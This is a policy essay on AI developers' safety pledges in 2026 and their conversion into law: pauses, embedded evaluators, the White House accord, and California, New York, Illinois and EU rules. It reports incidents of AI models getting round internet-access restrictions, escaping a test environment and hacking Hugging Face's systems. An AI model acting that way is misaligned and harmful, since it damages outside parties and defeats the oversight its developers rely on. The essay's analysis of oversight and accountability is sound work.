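Norms often survive modifications and disputes over how they apply. These changes are more worrying because they all reduced what the company had to do before releasing a model, and each company decides when its own exception applies. Still, none of the four companies argued that dangerous models need no safeguards, and their public explanations for the changes are some sign that the norm survives.

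### Pauses without a clear obligation

Developers stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, although they had argued that one company could achieve little by stopping. In August OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access.

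OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards during development, as well as before release, for a model at the "Critical" level, the higher of its two capability thresholds. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its new model had reached this level in cybersecurity, and in September it said the model had. The framework therefore required stronger protections, and a pause was one way to gain time to build them. The framework did not specify how long the pause should last or which training had to stop, so OpenAI could probably have complied in other ways.

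Anthropic had less of an obligation, because under version 3.0 of its policy it promised to delay highly capable models only in the two situations described in the appendix, and neither obviously applied. It seems to have done roughly what it had once pledged to do, without a pledge requiring it, although the pause was partial and short.

Self-interest may explain much of the decision to pause, because an agent that breaks into another organisation exposes its developer to lawsuits and embarrassment. Responsible Care, too, did more to prevent accidents, which hurt the company itself, than to prevent pollution. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that a developer would stop for a remote or shared danger. They do count against the strongest version of the argument about competitors, because neither company waited for Google, Meta or xAI to stop.

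### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. These *embedded evaluators* can watch a model being trained and question the staff, whereas outside testers usually see only the finished product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match the commitment (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

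OpenAI was openly responding to Anthropic, so the evidence of influence is stronger here than in most of the earlier cases. Recent security incidents had put both companies under pressure, but that does not explain why Altman chose the same remedy on the same day. His response suggests that Anthropic's example can still influence a competitor, at least when the promise is far less demanding than a pause.

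More than a hundred researchers and others soon tried to define what the pledge should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, called on all frontier developers to embed evaluators. The signatories said a developer should not own or govern its evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. They also wanted each company to use several organisations and let them disclose where they disagreed. Critics can cite the letter as a written standard, although no developer has to accept it.

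Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to confirm or refute. Apollo, itself an evaluator, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. The proposal would help against means–ends decoupling, because evaluators could find that a claim about how a model behaves is false even if the company had followed every procedure.

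Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet the open letter's conditions. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the work itself, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it sells Anthropic's products and so has a reason not to embarrass the company.

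The second arrangement was stronger. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees will get this access, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. They will not see users' data, legal material or details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to black out information in narrow categories agreed beforehand.

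That is much more than a company discloses when it reports on itself, as members of Responsible Care did. METR has also been involved with Anthropic's policy since 2023, so it knows the company unusually well but is less independent than an auditor ideally would be.

OpenAI moved more slowly and with some conflict. In October it dismissed three employees. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, embedded evaluation depends on staff who feel free to talk, and one of the dismissed employees wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to.

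On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz, an industry commentator, praised the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a later pledge, the White House accord, and did not mention Altman's. If he is right, OpenAI replaced Altman's promise with an easier one within ten weeks. He allowed that the agreements may be a first step towards the original promise, and OpenAI describes them as a first phase.

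### The White House accord

Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026, when President Trump met technology executives at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign. But both companies had signed the pledges of 2023 and 2024.

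The one-page accord, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), describes four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

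| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Main promise | Test models and share what the tests show | Publish a framework with limits on risk | Set up controls and have them audited |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside testing in some areas | Outside evaluators "as appropriate" | An independent auditor or evaluator for every signatory |
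| When to hold back a model | Not stated | If risks stay above the company's own limits | Not stated |
| Oversight in the company | Little detail | Assigned roles and responsibilities | A committee of independent board members |
| Place of law | The pledge lasts until regulation covers the same issues | Little detail | It "may make sense" to turn the steps into law |

The accord is clearer than its predecessors about who checks the companies. In 2023 the Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out that the commitments called for some outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Under the accord, every signatory must find an auditor, and anyone can see whether it has. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text prescribes no single testing method.

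The accord is weaker than the Seoul text on what a company must do about a dangerous model. Its signatories did not promise to set limits on risk, or to hold back a model that exceeds them. Their auditors will assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what its controls are meant to do, so a developer with weak controls could pass the audit if they work as designed. Responsible Care's auditors certified management systems in much the same way, with no discernible effect on emissions.

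Unlike Anthropic's February policy and OpenAI's rival clause, the signatories' promises did not depend on what competitors did. The signatories also declared themselves committed whether or not the law required it. Hiring an auditor is a small burden compared with delaying a model, so a company loses little if a rival declines to do the same. Developers seem willing to promise procedures unconditionally but attach conditions to their most burdensome promises.

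Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

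A president cannot make a text morally binding by declaring it so. If the accord expresses a norm, people will blame a signatory that ignores it. That blame would be most telling if it came from the other five companies or from an administration that has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The opening of the text makes every company responsible for developing its technology safely, so Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, are a useful test. If critics fault them for lacking an outside auditor, the expectation has become more than a promise among six firms.

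On 3 December administration officials met representatives of the signatories and set dates, with SpaceX attending for xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

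The accord's dates help critics by making violations easier to see. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with evaluators before the meeting, so meeting the December deadline requires more work from any signatory that did not. The companies that missed the Seoul deadline in 2025 faced few consequences. If a signatory is late this time, the response from the White House and the signatories that were on time will be better evidence of a norm than the number that met the deadline.

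## What changes when a pledge becomes law

A company that misses the White House accord's deadlines risks criticism but no fine, because no law requires it to meet them. Some of the developers' other promises now have legal force. The European Union regulated the most capable models in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

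### What legal force adds

Each of the ten paint makers would save $3 million a year by breaking its pledge on a harmful solvent and lose only $500,000. If the state writes the pledge into a statute, no firm can reword it alone, and a manager who wants an exception has to persuade legislators. The statute also names an enforcer, such as an attorney general, who, unlike a trade association, can demand a firm's documents and take it to court.

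A penalty deters the firm only if the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the $2.5 million a year the firm gains by breaking the rule. A $1 million penalty would fail even if the state caught every breach. With a $3 million penalty, the chance of paying would have to be above 83%, and with a $10 million penalty, above 25%.

Even a small penalty can help if it assures firms that their rivals will comply. In the industry where one firm had signed and nine were waiting for others, a law that binds all ten gives the nine a reason to stop waiting. This should appeal to AI developers, since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause largely because its competitors had made no such promise. But a law can only assure a company that its rivals will do what the law requires. If each developer may choose its own safeguards, a careful company knows that its rivals must have a framework,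 but not that they would hold back a dangerous model.

### When a fine becomes a price

Legal penalties can also weaken a norm. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents collected a child late. For four weeks the researchers only counted the late parents. Six of the centres then began fining parents 10 shekels (a little under $3), or about 0.7% of the monthly fee, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four introduced no fine and served as a comparison.

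Lateness at the six centres with the fine rose over the next few weeks and settled at almost twice its earlier level. It hardly changed at the other four. The six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but parents kept arriving just as late for the remaining four weeks of the study.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Once they saw it that way, removing the fine did not bring back the guilt. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not depend on guilt. Parents had not known what a centre might do if they were often late, and some may have feared losing their child's place. The fine showed them that the consequence was only 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the centre abolished it.

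The explanation about information applies fairly well to firms, because companies employ lawyers to estimate what a regulator will do. If the first developer to break its framework pays a trivial sum, the others will learn from it. The explanation about guilt applies less well. Executives deciding whether to release a model already weigh the costs and may have less guilt to lose than a parent who faces the same tired teacher every afternoon. An attorney general who sues a company also publicly accuses it of wrongdoing, which makes the penalty less like a charge on a monthly bill. The experiment tested only a very small fine, so it does not show that a large one would fail.

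For firms, the greater danger may be that managers stop asking whether a model is safe enough and ask only whether its release is legal. If a court later struck down the law or Congress overrode it, managers might not go back to asking about safety. The state laws face that possibility because President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports.

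### How the pledges entered the statute books

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be.

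New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows California's law closely. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the subjects California's law covers, which gives the attorney general more grounds to challenge a vague framework. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. But New York, like California, leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer.

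According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, in July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, which, unlike the other two laws, requires yearly independent audits. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. These conditions resemble those in the open letter on embedded evaluators, though the auditor checks the company's compliance and does not have to observe a model in training.

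The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these requirements. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

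The code's safety chapter requires a framework and specifies part of what it must contain. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and proceed with a model only if its risk is within that limit. This gives some legal weight to the central promise made at Seoul, although each company still proposes its own limit.

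| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, through the code |
| Who chooses the safeguards | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, but they must reduce the risk |
| Notice of a changed framework | Published with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Sent to the regulator within five working days, with reasons |
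| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum European fine would be $300 million. California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, though fines for several violations could add up. The day-care fine was a larger share of the monthly fee.

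### Can a developer lawfully loosen its framework?

In all three states, a developer can change its safety framework without anyone's approval. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the laws do not say what counts as a good justification. California's law also does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). The companies had already promised in Seoul to explain changes publicly, so the laws mainly add a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

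Read literally, the 30-day rule allows a company to announce a change after acting on it. Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing any model that significantly helps novices make a pathogen, and its new model does. The company deletes the rule on 1 March, releases the model on 2 March and publishes the change on 31 March. An attorney general could argue that the old framework binds the company until it publishes a new one. The company would also struggle to hide what it had done, because by the day of release it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and the summary must not be misleading. It would be safer for the company to publish the looser framework before the model or with it.

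Releasing the model while the old rule still stood would be illegal. The law therefore penalizes companies for breaking their promises, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

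A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legal document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later it dropped the pledge to pause from the voluntary document. An attorney general might argue that both documents count as frameworks under the law, which defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. That argument would probably have made no difference here, because Anthropic published its reasons along with the change.

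A federal contract may also release a developer from its legal duty to keep a pledge. California's law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and the federal government. If a Department of War contract required a company to remove a safeguard that its framework promised, the company could argue that the contract overrode the law.

New York and Illinois may make it a little harder for companies to loosen their frameworks. New York has given a new office the power to require further reporting, and the office could perhaps use that power to demand earlier notice of changes. In Illinois, the auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework. But if a company follows a weak framework, the auditor has no breach to report.

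In Europe a developer can also revise its framework, but its duty to reduce systemic risk stays the same. The Commission can find that a looser framework no longer meets the Act, even if the company announced the change properly. A signatory also cannot remove any of the four risks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its own framework in 2025, but because it signed the code, it still has to assess harmful manipulation.

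### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under California's law came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan reports that, at that level, the framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

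OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

This was an application dispute, but the law raises its stakes. OpenAI had to publish a new version and a justification if it changed its framework, but not if it only clarified it. Acting in good faith might not protect the company, because the law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty or ruling on the claim is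 publicly known, so other developers still cannot tell how much freedom they have to interpret their own frameworks.

California's larger case relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he had subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

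Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company's public assurances have become part of the case against it, as Nike's did in 1998. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major developer had identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident.

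Bonta may have preferred the older laws because Senate Bill 53 fits the incident poorly. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or at least a billion dollars of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The older laws also offer stronger remedies than Senate Bill 53, which provides only a penalty. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If he wins, developers may fear general laws against deception and dangerous conduct more than Senate Bill 53, which was written specifically for them.

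Employees are likely to provide evidence in future cases. California's law protects those who work on serious risks if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not mention outside evaluators. After the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October, this gap could matter as companies give more evaluators access.

### Did pledges hasten the law or delay it?

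The pledges may have made it easier to pass laws. The legislatures of California and New York both wrote into their statutes that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, and that not all developers were reporting consistently enough. Both then made frameworks compulsory. California's law came two years after Anthropic's first policy, and legislators could copy a format that companies had already shown to be workable.

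Legislators could also cite companies' pledges to argue for regulation. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed a stricter law, Senate Bill 1047, which would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He defended it by saying that it would require large developers to do the safety testing they had already promised. The pledges made it harder for the companies to call testing unreasonable, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

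On the other reading, pledges delayed regulation and let the largest companies decide its content. The White House commitments of 2023, which were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, can support either view. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* shows that in August 2026 OpenAI still described state laws as a possible foundation for a national standard, because Congress had not provided one.

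Companies' influence shows most clearly in what legislators removed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version of Senate Bill 53 that required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill. In New York, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The legislature had also passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text omits it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, likewise attributes New York's weaker requirements to industry pressure.

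However, this lobbying is weak evidence that pledges delayed legislation, because companies would probably have fought these bills even if they had promised nothing. It would be stronger evidence if a legislator had voted against a bill because they thought the pledges were enough. California's governor gave a different reason for his 2024 veto, mainly that the bill targeted large models regardless of how people used them. The idea that incumbents wanted law to burden smaller rivals also fits the evidence poorly, since all three state laws exempt developers with revenue below $500 million from the duty to have a framework.

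There is better evidence from Europe that governments have considered self-regulation as a substitute for law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, instead of binding rules in the AI Act. The proposal failed, and the final Act included binding rules for these developers. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, two years before the White House commitments, so the move to regulate did not depend on companies making pledges first.

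The pledges' effect on the content of the state laws is much easier to see than their effect on the timing. California adopted the companies' own format, including the freedom to revise it, and New York and Illinois largely followed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. That standard has become stricter since 2025, because Illinois restored the audits that California had dropped. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. The timing suggests that a public failure changed OpenAI's position more than three years of pledges had.
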